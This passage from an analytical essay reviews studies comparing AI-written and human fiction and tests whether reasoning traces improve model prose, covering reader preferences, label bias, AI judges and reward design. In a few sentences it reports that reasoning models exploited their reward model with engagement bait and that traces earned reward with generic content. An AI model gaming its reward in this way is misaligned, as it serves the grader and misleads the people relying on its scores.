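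Whether Premise 2 holds therefore depends on the kind of text. Training can do in advance much of the work that people do in steps when a text resembles many others, but if the text depends on a new combination of facts or choices, someone or something has to work through the consequences.

### A forecast of more than ten years

Harth used this account to forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take more than ten years, perhaps 15, even without unforeseen obstacles. AGI would have to do better than a smart person working on a problem for ten years. In February 2025, o3 and DeepSeek's models could manage about four consecutive steps on Harth's rough scale, though Harth admitted to inventing the numbers. But if sequential reasoning turned out to be a single trick, models might go from four steps to a thousand in two years.

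Later results on software suggest faster progress than a slow increase from four steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it. One of its staff made forecasts for software engineering on January 14, 2026, and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence the following month that they already seemed much too conservative. In April, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI systems could often complete very large software engineering tasks if checking the result was easy and took few resources. Greenblatt treated tasks that also require no new ideas as a separate category.

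These results fit the order of Harth's types, since progress was fastest where a computer can verify the work and the task needs no new concepts. They don't settle a forecast that runs to 2035 or beyond. They also give little support to the single pass, because systems of this kind write reasoning traces and often run inside scaffolds. And they provide little evidence about stories and essays, where most judgements belong to type B.

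## Where models write better than people and where they do not

Premise 3 is that the model's result is better than people's, but "better" can mean several things. Suppose a person and a model each write a version of the story about the letter. People who read for pleasure might choose the model's version because it is easier to follow, while editors choose the person's. The model's version might have a more original plot, or do more to persuade readers to forgive their own mothers, even if they enjoy it less. It might also beat a talented student's version but fall far short of one by Alice Munro. Each experiment therefore supports premise 3 only for the meaning of "better" that it tested.

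### Excerpts in the style of well-known authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues had two groups of readers judge the excerpts. One was the 28 trained writers, who compared each other's work with the models' but never judged their own. The other was 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited online.

The models wrote under two conditions. In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, and the researchers paired each of these 150 excerpts with one from a model. In the fine-tuned condition, 30 versions of GPT-4o, each trained on the books of one living author, wrote one excerpt each. Each excerpt was paired with all three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs. To judge quality, readers chose the better-written excerpt in a pair. To judge style,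 they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt closer to it. They made 10,920 choices in all, without knowing who had written each excerpt.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When trained readers judged quality, they chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 58% of the time. Its odds of winning were therefore 58 to 42, or about 1.38, and the human excerpt's odds were 42 to 58, or about 0.72. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9 (1.87 before rounding). A ratio of 1 would be a tie, and a ratio below 1 means that readers preferred the human excerpts. If p is the share of choices that went to the model, then

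OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))².

Because of the square, these ratios look more extreme than the percentages they come from. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human text, but those readers chose the human excerpt between two and a half and three times as often as the model's. The table gives each odds ratio with the model's share of the choices in brackets. The shares for the prompted models come from the formula above.

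| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report more lopsided figures for the same experts, who preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% of cases after the models were fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and Dhillon probably counted each pair of texts once, using the majority vote of its three expert judges.

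Whether a prompted model writes better than a trained writer depends on the reader. General readers slightly preferred the model's prose, but trained readers clearly did not. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model, though the trained readers' preference on quality was modest. That result is based on 270 choices about 30 AI excerpts. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to the model winning between about 52% and 63% of the choices.

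Trained readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts, it was 0.67 for trained readers and 0.12 for general readers. The trained readers' 58% therefore probably means that the model clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others, rather than having a slight edge on every pair. General readers favoured the model more as a group, but they hardly agreed on which excerpts were good.

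Chakrabarty and Dhillon also read the reasons judges gave. General readers mostly wrote about flow, clarity and organisation, often saying one excerpt was easier to follow. Trained readers wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning of the piece. Leaving the widow's laugh unexplained may count against an excerpt with general readers but in its favour with trained readers.

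Constantin's worry about readers who don't concentrate applies mainly to the general readers. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but the two excerpts can total 900 words, which most people need three or four minutes to read. The readers' written reasons are a better safeguard, because the researchers could flag anyone whose explanations were generic or contradicted their choices.

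The fine-tuned model won more than half the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically significant for 21 of them, so the result does not depend on a few authors who are easy to imitate. However, these counts pool both groups of readers, and general readers cast seven of every eight votes.

### What the models were competing with

The 28 writers, aged 25 to 35, were skilled, and several have since signed contracts with major publishers. But the task required them to write like someone else. Chakrabarty and Dhillon themselves point out that American writing programmes have taught students since the 1960s to find their own voice. A writer who has spent years doing that may not do their best work when paid $75 to imitate Hemingway.

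The preparation was also unequal. Each writer had only the sample passages and whatever they had already read by the author, while each fine-tuned model had trained on all of the author's available books. A writer who had spent months studying a single author might be a fairer opponent. The real authors did not compete either. Their passages served only as a standard for style, and nobody had to judge whether the model's version of a Han Kang scene was better written than Han Kang's. The experiment therefore can't show that the model equals the best human work.

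The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test that compared ChatGPT with better-known writers working in their own styles. Lawrence (2025) asked blog readers to rate eight very short stories and guess which were by ChatGPT. The human stories were by Lawrence, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Robin Hobb, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The readers guessed no better than chance. They rated an AI story highest, and the AI stories also scored higher on average. One of the authors took the test, got four of five guesses wrong and put two AI stories at the top. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, a newsletter article openly enthusiastic about AI fiction, puts the number of readers at 964 and names the model as ChatGPT 5.

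Lawrence warns that the test was not scientifically rigorous. The readers were volunteers, and there were only eight stories. PC Gamer adds that the writers are novelists, some of whom write series of very long books, and that very short fiction suits a language model better. Still, this result is harder to attribute to inexperienced human writers. They may have been poor at very short fiction, in which case the model beat famous novelists at a form they rarely write.

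The New York Times ran a much larger blind quiz in 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and that 54% preferred the AI text. With so many participants, the eight-point lead is not due to chance. But people who choose to take a quiz about AI writing may not read like everyone else, and the result also depends on which passages the newspaper picked.

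### Complete stories

In *Bot or not* (Judgment and Decision Making, 2026), Villanova University psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 adults each read one complete short story. People had written three of the six stories, and ChatGPT had written the other three on similar themes, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports in *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. On average, readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026).

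In two further experiments, 905 people read one human and one AI story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 52% of the time in one experiment and 40% in the other, where most people took the AI story for the human one. People who said they knew a lot about fiction did no better than the rest, but those who said they knew a lot about AI did better, perhaps because they had learned to recognise patterns in its writing.

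The 1,682 readers judged only three human stories, so one dull story could have skewed the result. Testing whether ChatGPT generally writes better stories than people requires many stories from each side, preferably by many writers. The excerpt study is stronger on this point, with 150 human excerpts by 28 writers. *Bot or not* adds that readers can prefer AI text even when it is a complete story.

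### What a label does

Sears and Weisberg also told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who really wrote it. Readers liked the AI stories better, and they liked any story better if they believed that a person had written it. The highest ratings therefore went to AI stories that readers thought a person had written, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports.

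Labeling creative writing as AI-generated lowers readers' ratings of it, and this effect seems hard to remove. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, and the researchers told some of them that a person was the author. The AI label lowered ratings across poetry and prose, first and third person, different emotional tones, and heroes who were people, animals, aliens or robots. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that readers also find text with such a label less authentic.

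Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the same short story, labelled as written by either a human or an AI, and measured how much money and work they would give to read the ending. Readers who saw the AI label had a lower opinion of the story, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much for the ending as those who saw the human label. Their lower opinion may partly reflect disapproval of AI authorship rather than a worse reading experience.

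For premise 3, the label saying whether a person or a model wrote the text is a source of bias that blind tests are meant to remove, but they may not remove it for experts. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text, recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher Pangram's AI score for a prompted excerpt, the less trained readers liked it. General readers didn't seem to mind. Trained readers may have noticed the same signs of AI writing and judged the excerpts as if they had been labelled.

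If so, their dislike of prompted text could be a dislike of AI rather than of the prose. The researchers found that the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices, and that three stylistic features together accounted for about 25%. The rest could be due to faults that the measures missed, or to prejudice. A test could settle this by giving trained readers a prompted excerpt under a respected writer's name and seeing whether they forgive the clichés.

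### Originality and AI judges

A reader can enjoy an unoriginal story, so Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked about originality separately from ten other qualities, including surprise, fluency and overall creativity. They took 100 stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts, and had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) write another 100 stories of 200 to 500 words. Then 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

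The readers found little difference between the AI and human stories. For originality, the AI stories averaged 3.18 and the human stories 3.13. For surprise, the averages were 3.07 and 3.20. Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI stories scored significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration, and no other differences were significant. With 11 comparisons, even these two results could be partly luck. The authenticity result is odd, since readers were judging whether a text seemed to have its own heartfelt style or to be mechanical.

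The experiment was not designed to find small differences, and each story had only about two ratings. The people and the models also wrote from different prompts. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and many of them may have read the stories in Italian. Gemini translated the human stories, while each AI model translated its own, so the human prose may have lost some of what made it distinctive. The human writers were Reddit users, who are mostly amateurs, and matching them on originality is much easier than beating trained writers on quality.

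The researchers also had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate the same stories, and its ratings differed from the human readers'. It gave every AI story the full 5 points for originality, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, value and overall creativity. It rated the human stories lower on all 11 qualities. The widest gap was in novelty, where the AI stories averaged 4.90 and the human stories 4.20. The human readers' novelty ratings for the two groups were only 0.15 points apart.

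| Quality | Human readers: human stories | Human readers: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Llama had not written any of the stories, so what Tutone and colleagues call self-preference seems to be a bias towards AI text in general, or towards the polish that such text has. Even among the human stories, its scores for surprise were unrelated to the readers' scores. Readers' ratings of creativity correlated mainly with novelty, originality and surprise, while Llama's correlated mainly with elaboration, the richness of detail. The researchers tested only one judge, and a stronger model might do better. But a claim that models write better than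 people is weak evidence for premise 3 if the judge was another model. Developers who use such judges in training also risk teaching a model to write whatever other models score highly.

Simple statistics did no better than Llama. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text consists of phrases that don't already appear on the web, had almost no relation to what readers considered creative. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, had a weak relation in the wrong direction, since readers found the more predictable stories slightly more effective. This fits the majority vote result in the chess experiments with weak players. A model that leans towards common choices avoids blunders, and readers seem to reward that, at least when they read one story at a time.

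Reading one story at a time also hides how similar the stories may be. Suppose a magazine editor receives 100 stories about a letter, all by the same model, and in 80 of them the letter turns out to be from the mother. Any one of the 80 might win a blind comparison with a human story, but the editor would be unlikely to publish two of them. Tutone and colleagues saw a small sign of this problem. They had to tell the models to vary the length of their stories, because models given the same instructions repeatedly tend to produce texts of nearly identical length.

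The excerpt study couldn't show whether a model's stories resemble one another either, because each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which help from generative AI made individual stories more creative but made the stories more alike as a group. They also quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who describes ChatGPT's voice as polite, predictable, inoffensive and upbeat, and says great fiction is none of these. Fine-tuning on one author may make a model's writing less polite, but it is less clear that it would give the model a hundred different ideas for the same scene.

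### Stories that persuade

People also write to change minds, and the most persuasive story need not be the one readers enjoy most. In 2024 the communication researchers Chu and Liu ran three experiments, which Hamilton summarises for the University of Florida. They compared human-written stories from earlier studies of persuasion with versions ChatGPT wrote from those studies' descriptions and materials. More than 2,000 people read the stories, each with a label naming either a person or AI as the author.

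Chu and Liu found that the AI stories persuaded readers about as well as the human ones, but readers found them less absorbing. Sears and Weisberg's readers found the AI stories more absorbing. The two results may not conflict, because ChatGPT improved between the studies and the stories had different purposes. A tie on persuasion still falls short of premise 3. Chu and Liu's human texts were also materials for experiments, which researchers choose for making a point clearly rather than for literary merit. A skilled speechwriter or advertising copywriter would have been harder to match.

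In an article for Down To Earth, Chu and Liu suggest that an engaging story needs good writing, believability, creativity and lived experience. They think AI does well on the first two and falls short on the others. Readers' ratings only partly support this. Readers in Tutone and colleagues' study saw no significant difference in creativity between AI and human stories, and readers who can't tell who wrote a story don't know whether its author lived through it. Lived experience may matter more to readers who know who the author is, especially in something like a war memoir. If so, it is part of the label effect.

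### Which texts came from a single pass

Premise 4 is that the model ran no equivalent of the writer's sequence of thoughts. A comparison is relevant to this premise only if the model wrote in one pass and nobody chose among several attempts.

Selection alone can create a large advantage. Suppose a model and a writer are equally good, and the quality of each attempt varies at random. If someone generates k stories with the model, picks the best and compares it with a single attempt by the writer, then the chance that the model's story is the better one is

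P = k / (k + 1),

because each of the k + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best of all. With one attempt each, the model wins half the time. With the best of four, it wins 80% of the time, although it is no better at writing. The person who picked the story has done some of the reviewing in Flower and Hayes's model. Of course, a writer who tries four openings and keeps one is doing the same thing, which is a large part of what drafting is for.

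The prompted excerpts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest to pure one-pass writing. The three models did not write reasoning traces, and the researchers sampled at the standard temperature of 1. For the fine-tuned excerpts, the researchers had a model try again when it copied phrases from the real author or left out part of the required content, though they say both were rare. GPT-4o then went over the excerpts in a separate call, with instructions to fix grammar, spelling, punctuation, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies.

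That second call is a light revision, so the fine-tuned excerpts took at least two thoughts. Trained readers preferred these excerpts to human writing but disliked the prompted text, which was written in a single pass. General readers preferred both to human writing.

The clean-up probably isn't why the model won. Correcting tenses and typing errors doesn't turn a cliché into a good image, and the prompted models, whose grammar was presumably fine, lost badly with trained readers. Most of the improvement must come from the fine-tuning, which changed the model's parameters but gave it no extra steps while it wrote. This supports the idea that training can do in advance some of the work that writers do in drafts. Across all 30 authors, the amount of training text showed no relation to how often the model won, even though the model that imitated Tony Tulathimutte learned from two books and the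 one that imitated Haruki Murakami from 22. But the clean-up also covered "logical inconsistencies", which can be serious errors. If the raw excerpt had the widow leave the room and then speak from her chair, fixing that may have changed the result. Running the same comparison on the raw excerpts would show how much the clean-up contributed.

The other comparisons are less useful for premise 4, mostly because it is unclear how the model worked.

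| Comparison | Model | How the model produced the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | One pass | General readers preferred AI on quality; trained readers preferred people |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | One pass, occasional new attempts, then a clean-up by GPT-4o | Both groups preferred AI |
| *Bot or not* | ChatGPT | Unclear, including whether anyone selected the stories | Readers rated AI higher |
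| Lawrence | ChatGPT 5 | Unclear; the model can reason before it answers | Readers rated AI higher |
| Tutone and colleagues | Five models of 2025 | One prompt per story; at least some models probably reasoned first | Little difference |
| Chu and Liu | ChatGPT, 2024 or earlier | Probably without a reasoning trace; selection unclear | Equally persuasive, less absorbing |

In the study by Tutone and colleagues, 20 of the 100 AI stories came from Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning users can't switch off. The model probably wrote each of these stories after a hidden reasoning trace, which could have held an outline or a rejected ending. If such a story wins, outside readers can't tell whether a single pass would have done as well. The same problem affects most comparisons from 2025 on that use a leading chatbot with its normal settings.

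### From an excerpt to a book

All these texts were short. Chakrabarty and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at 450 words. An excerpt of that length isolates voice and style, which a writer has to sustain in any longer work. They also think a language model cannot yet keep a story coherent, well written and thematically consistent over thousands of words without help, though they say it is only a matter of time before one can. They based this view on models from 2024, and the leading models have improved a great deal since, but the comparison provides no evidence about longer texts.

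Fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, would cost a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge $25,000 for the same length. Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that the $81 covers only raw text, which a person would still have to guide, assemble and edit.

Sales give some indirect evidence about whole books. *News Summary*, which Holloway writes for an association of independent authors, reports on another study by Chakrabarty. It examined more than 14,000 self-published titles and found that those with signs of AI generation sold less than the others. Worse writing could explain this, but people who use AI to write a book may also publish in more crowded genres or spend less on covers and advertising. The label effect may also keep away readers who suspect AI. Sales therefore can't show that models write worse books, and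 they don't support the claim that models write better ones.

A 100,000-word novel is as long as 222 of the experiment's excerpts. Even if a fine-tuned model could write each one well enough that trained readers preferred it to a human version 58% of the time, it would need a description of what each excerpt should contain. In the experiment, each description came from a passage that an author had already planned, written and revised. For a new novel, a person or the model would have to write all 222 descriptions and keep them consistent, so that a character who dies in the fortieth isn't alive in the ninetieth. Together, the descriptions would be a very detailed outline, and a model that writes an outline first is no longer writing in one pass.

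## Whether reasoning before writing improves the text

If good writing requires an organised sequence of thoughts, a model should write better when it first works through those thoughts in a reasoning trace than when it writes the text straight away. Developers train a reasoning model by having it attempt each problem many times and reinforcing the traces that led to high-scoring answers. This method suits mathematics because a program can compare each answer with a known solution, which a story doesn't have.

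In 2024 there was little reason to expect that reasoning first would improve prose much. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, of models writing out their reasoning and answering directly. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without.

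The researchers also tested planning separately from carrying out the plan. On mathematics and logic problems, a plan alone produced only part of the gain, and models did much better when they also wrote out the intermediate results. When models had to plan a free-form response before giving it, another model rated the responses only slightly higher. But nearly all this reasoning came from prompts such as "think step by step", and reinforcement learning has since taught models to reason at much greater length.

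### A gain of about one percent

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison using reasoning models on two writing tests, graded by language models, and two sets of competition mathematics problems. WritingBench has more than 1,200 tasks, from fiction to legal and business documents, and HelloBench includes summaries, long answers and continuations of a text. Each cell in the table gives the score without reasoning, then with it.

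| Model | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH500 | AIME 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → R1 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Only the Qwen3-8B row compares the same network with and without reasoning, since the other two rows pair separately trained models. A point on WritingBench also isn't equivalent to a point on a mathematics test. Still, WritingBench can detect differences in quality. Going from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the score by 4.4 points, about seven times as much as reasoning did.

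### What the traces contain

To find out why the gain was so small, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for five patterns in the reasoning traces of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. For each pattern, the table adds the nearest process in Flower and Hayes's model of writing and an example from an imagined trace for the story about the letter.

| Pattern | Example | Nearest writing process |
|---|---|---|
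| Subgoal setting | "First the letter arrives, then she recognises the handwriting." | Planning |
| Backward chaining | "She burns the letter at the end, so the stove has to be lit." | Planning |
| Answer verification | "It's under 500 words and in the first person, as requested." | Reviewing |
| Backtracking | "The brother is dead by then, so he can't have posted it." | Reviewing |
| Summarization | "The opening is settled, and the ending is still to do." | Monitoring |

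Verification and backtracking did much to produce correct answers in the mathematics traces but were largely absent from the writing traces, where subgoal setting dominated. The models planned their texts but hardly reviewed them. They mostly turn plans into sentences after the trace ends, so the trace probably contains few sentences to review. The finished text is then like a first draft written from a careful outline.

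On tasks other than writing, reasoning training seems to make models review their work more. For *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses by 15 small open models to problems in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and image interpretation. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, depending on the test, and the other models did so in 3% to 15%. The reasoning models also expressed doubt and tried out alternatives far more often. On the text-only mathematics and general knowledge tests, however, both kinds of model planned in about nine out of ten responses.

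Among the text-only models, responses that expressed uncertainty were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't, while responses with self-correction were correct 12.4 points more often. Hard questions might cause both doubt and mistakes, so Nyandwi and colleagues also had one model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. Within the same problem, expressing doubt made almost no difference to the reasoning version's accuracy, but attempts with self-correction were right 27 points more often. Teaching a model to write "Wait" more often would therefore not help unless the model also found and corrected mistakes.

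### Teaching a model to review its draft

Liu and colleagues built training examples in which reviewing the text leads to repairs. They chose writing tasks on which an existing model fell furthest short of a good reference text, and had two models work on each task.

1. A writer model produces a first version.
2. A judge model scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria for that task, and lists its faults.
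3. The writer model rewords the criticism as its own thoughts, including phrases like "Wait, I found that...", and proposes repairs.
4. The writer model revises the text, and the judge scores it again. The program keeps the revision only if the score has risen.
5. The process stops when the score is high enough, or after three rounds at most.

The finished example has a trace with the initial plan, the first draft and the successive criticisms, but not the intermediate versions, followed by the last version as the answer. A model trained on such examples learns to do in a single run what took two models several calls.

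After fine-tuning Qwen3 on 3,000 examples, the researchers applied reinforcement learning on another 5,000 tasks. The reward depended on both the text and the trace:

R = αR_a + (1 − α)R_p if R_a > 0, and R = R_a otherwise.

R_a is 1 if a judge model rates the new text above the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. R_p is the average score of the criticisms in the trace. A criticism scores +1 if it identifies a real problem and proposes a suitable repair that appears in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The researchers set α to 0.25.

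As printed, the formula can reward successful criticisms more than a better story. Suppose a story beats the reference, and three of the four criticisms in its trace succeed. Then R_p is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A story that only ties the reference but has four successful criticisms earns 0.875. A winning story whose criticisms all fail earns −0.5, which is less than the zero a losing story earns.

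It worked anyway, at least by the judges' scores. The table follows the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 through different kinds of training.

| Training | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 71.84 |
| Fine-tuning on the final texts, without traces | 76.70 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger reasoning model's output | 78.82 |
| Fine-tuning on the full examples, with reviewing | 80.71 |
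| The same, then reinforcement learning that rewards only the text | 82.22 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning that rewards text and trace | 83.80 |

OpenAI's GPT-5, a far larger model, scored 85.87. Rewarding the trace also made traces about 20% shorter, because the model wrote fewer pointless criticisms.

The second row matters most for premise 2. Fine-tuning on the full examples raised the score by 8.9 points, while fine-tuning on the final texts alone raised it by 4.9. More than half of the improvement therefore came from better examples of finished writing, as one would expect if much of a writer's work can be done in advance, during training. The traces added the other 4.0 points, several times what ordinary reasoning had added to the model before fine-tuning.

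In this experiment, language models wrote the rubrics, criticised the drafts, supplied the rewards and graded the results. Three human experts agreed with the judge models' evaluations about 90% of the time in a sample of 100 tasks, but they saw each score and its justification first, and it is easier to accept a plausible verdict than to reach the same one independently. Llama gave every AI story a perfect originality score in Tutone and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason for caution about grades from models. Nobody reported asking readers whether the reviewed stories were better.

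### How to reward a story

One way around a judge is to use a book that somebody has already written. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, gave a model a summary of a novel so far, descriptions of its main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The model reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan. The researchers then measured how much the plan helped a second copy of the model predict the real next chapter:

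I = [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)] × 100.

Here, x is the story material, a is the plan, y is the real chapter, and PPL is the perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. A plan that lowers the perplexity from 10 to 9.8 improves it by 2%, which is enough for the full reward. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made predictions slightly worse on average.

People preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to those from the baselines on almost every measure. The baselines included the same system without the training and a model fine-tuned directly on chapters. The effect was larger in science fiction and fantasy. This is good evidence that better reasoning can improve a story, because the judges were human and the training changed only the planning model.

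But the reward favours only plans that fit the chapter the novelist actually wrote. If the widow laughs at the funeral in the novel, a plan in which she walks out won't score well, even if the scene would be equally good. Traces can also earn this reward while containing little about the story. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) found that training of this kind led to repetitive traces full of generic writing advice. To discourage such traces, it subtracted credit when a trace also made a random chapter from another book more likely.

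Most other researchers train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of texts to predict which text they would prefer. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) combined such a model with rewards for suitable length and correct format. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, instructing one to plan and reflect before writing and the other to write directly. The copy that reasoned first started out worse but eventually reached a rating of about 1,200 on long writing tasks, against 700 for the other. On the chess scale, a 500-point lead corresponds to winning about 95% of the time.

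This comparison doesn't show whether readers would also see such a large effect of reasoning, because the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the same network from which the researchers had built their reward model for writing quality. The reasoning version may have learned in training to produce what this network scores highly. The final LongWriter-Zero, which also had extra pretraining on books and articles, did badly in later tests elsewhere, where it ran far past the requested length and repeated itself heavily.

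Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran the best-controlled comparisons. They used a reward model to train small Llama and Qwen models on everyday requests, with one version of each model reasoning before it answered and another answering directly. Reasoning raised the score on a creative writing test in five of the six main pairs, by 0.7 to 4.8 points out of 100. In the sixth, the score fell from 84.2 to 80.9. Here too, language models graded the writing.

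The sixth pair started from Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers trained it again with other reward models. Reasoning lowered the creative writing score by 7.9 points with a weaker reward model and by 1.8 points with a stronger one. Three runs are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the idea that reasoning does harm when the reward measures quality poorly. The reasoning models also exploited the reward in subtler ways, such as engagement bait, while their twins that wrote directly raised their scores with surface features such as bullet lists.

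Reasoning practised on mathematics transferred poorly to creative writing. A Llama model of the same size that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output scored only 60.0. Before training on everyday requests, a model tended to plan sections and subsections in order. Afterwards, it first listed the requirements, then grouped related ideas and went back to refine earlier parts of the plan. In Flower and Hayes's terms, the model was reviewing its plan before it had a draft.

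### Long stories from a small model

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used a much more detailed judge. Its rubric has six merits, including character depth and narrative arc, and ten faults, including predictable plots, weak dialogue and overexplaining. The researchers added a penalty for overwrought language after finding that models trained towards the merits wrote purple prose. They also scaled down the reward for stories below the requested length, because shorter stories had an unfair advantage in containing fewer sentences to find fault with.

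Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 prompts drawn from published short stories. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and the training program added the original human story as a sixth. The model learned to favour stories that scored above the average of its own five. The human story usually scored higher, so the model still had a better example to learn from even when its own stories had become much alike. The procedure cost less than $500.

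On the researchers' rubric, where faults can push the total below zero, the average score rose from 18.5 to 52.1, or to 49.7 without the human stories. The human stories helped more on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, although no training story was longer than 4,000. Plain fine-tuning on the same stories, each paired with a trace invented by another model, gave an average of −60.6. Invented traces did help in *COIG-Writer* (2025), which reconstructed the thinking behind good Chinese texts. Training on it raised the result for Chinese creative writing from about 36% to 63%, but only when the training data included about twelve general examples for each creative one.

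Unlike Liu and colleagues, Rajendhran and colleagues had people rate the texts without knowing which model wrote them. Two annotators scored a sample of 60 prompts and texts, including some that weren't stories. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained model beat its original version 67.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. Against a model three times its size, it won 51.2% of the time, which is roughly even. The annotators often gave the same text different scores, so these percentages are less precise than they look.

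Annotators praised the trained model's voice and atmosphere but complained of heavy jargon and contradictory details. One liked a story about a hacker on a date but added that "the good writing doesn't save the logical incoherence throughout the story". Writers usually catch such faults by rereading. The model wrote a reasoning trace before each story, but its reward depended only on the story, so training did not directly encourage it to check a draft.

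POLARIS shows that reinforcement learning can improve a small model's prose enough for people to notice. It doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because the researchers didn't train a version without it.

### Two explanations for small gains

Prose may need little serial reasoning, and *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) offers a possible reason. It describes written reasoning as a way to choose the right path through a tree of plausible next steps. In a proof, most paths lead nowhere, so choosing well matters. The paper says its theory may not cover creative writing, where the acceptable answers are as varied as the possible prompts. If a letter in a story could come from the mother, the brother or a stranger, and each choice would make a good story, a model loses little by taking the first path it finds.

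Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded without writing a reasoning trace, which supports this explanation for short passages. A large share of the R2-Write gain came from finished texts alone, which also supports it.

The other explanation, that training has not yet rewarded the right kind of reasoning, better fits what happened when researchers changed the training. Models that had learned to reason mainly on mathematics hardly reviewed their prose, and reasoning hardly helped them. When Liu and colleagues taught a model to review, its reasoning traces raised its score by several points. Readers in Gurung and Lapata's study preferred chapters written from plans that training had improved. If prose gained nothing from reasoning in steps, neither change should have helped.

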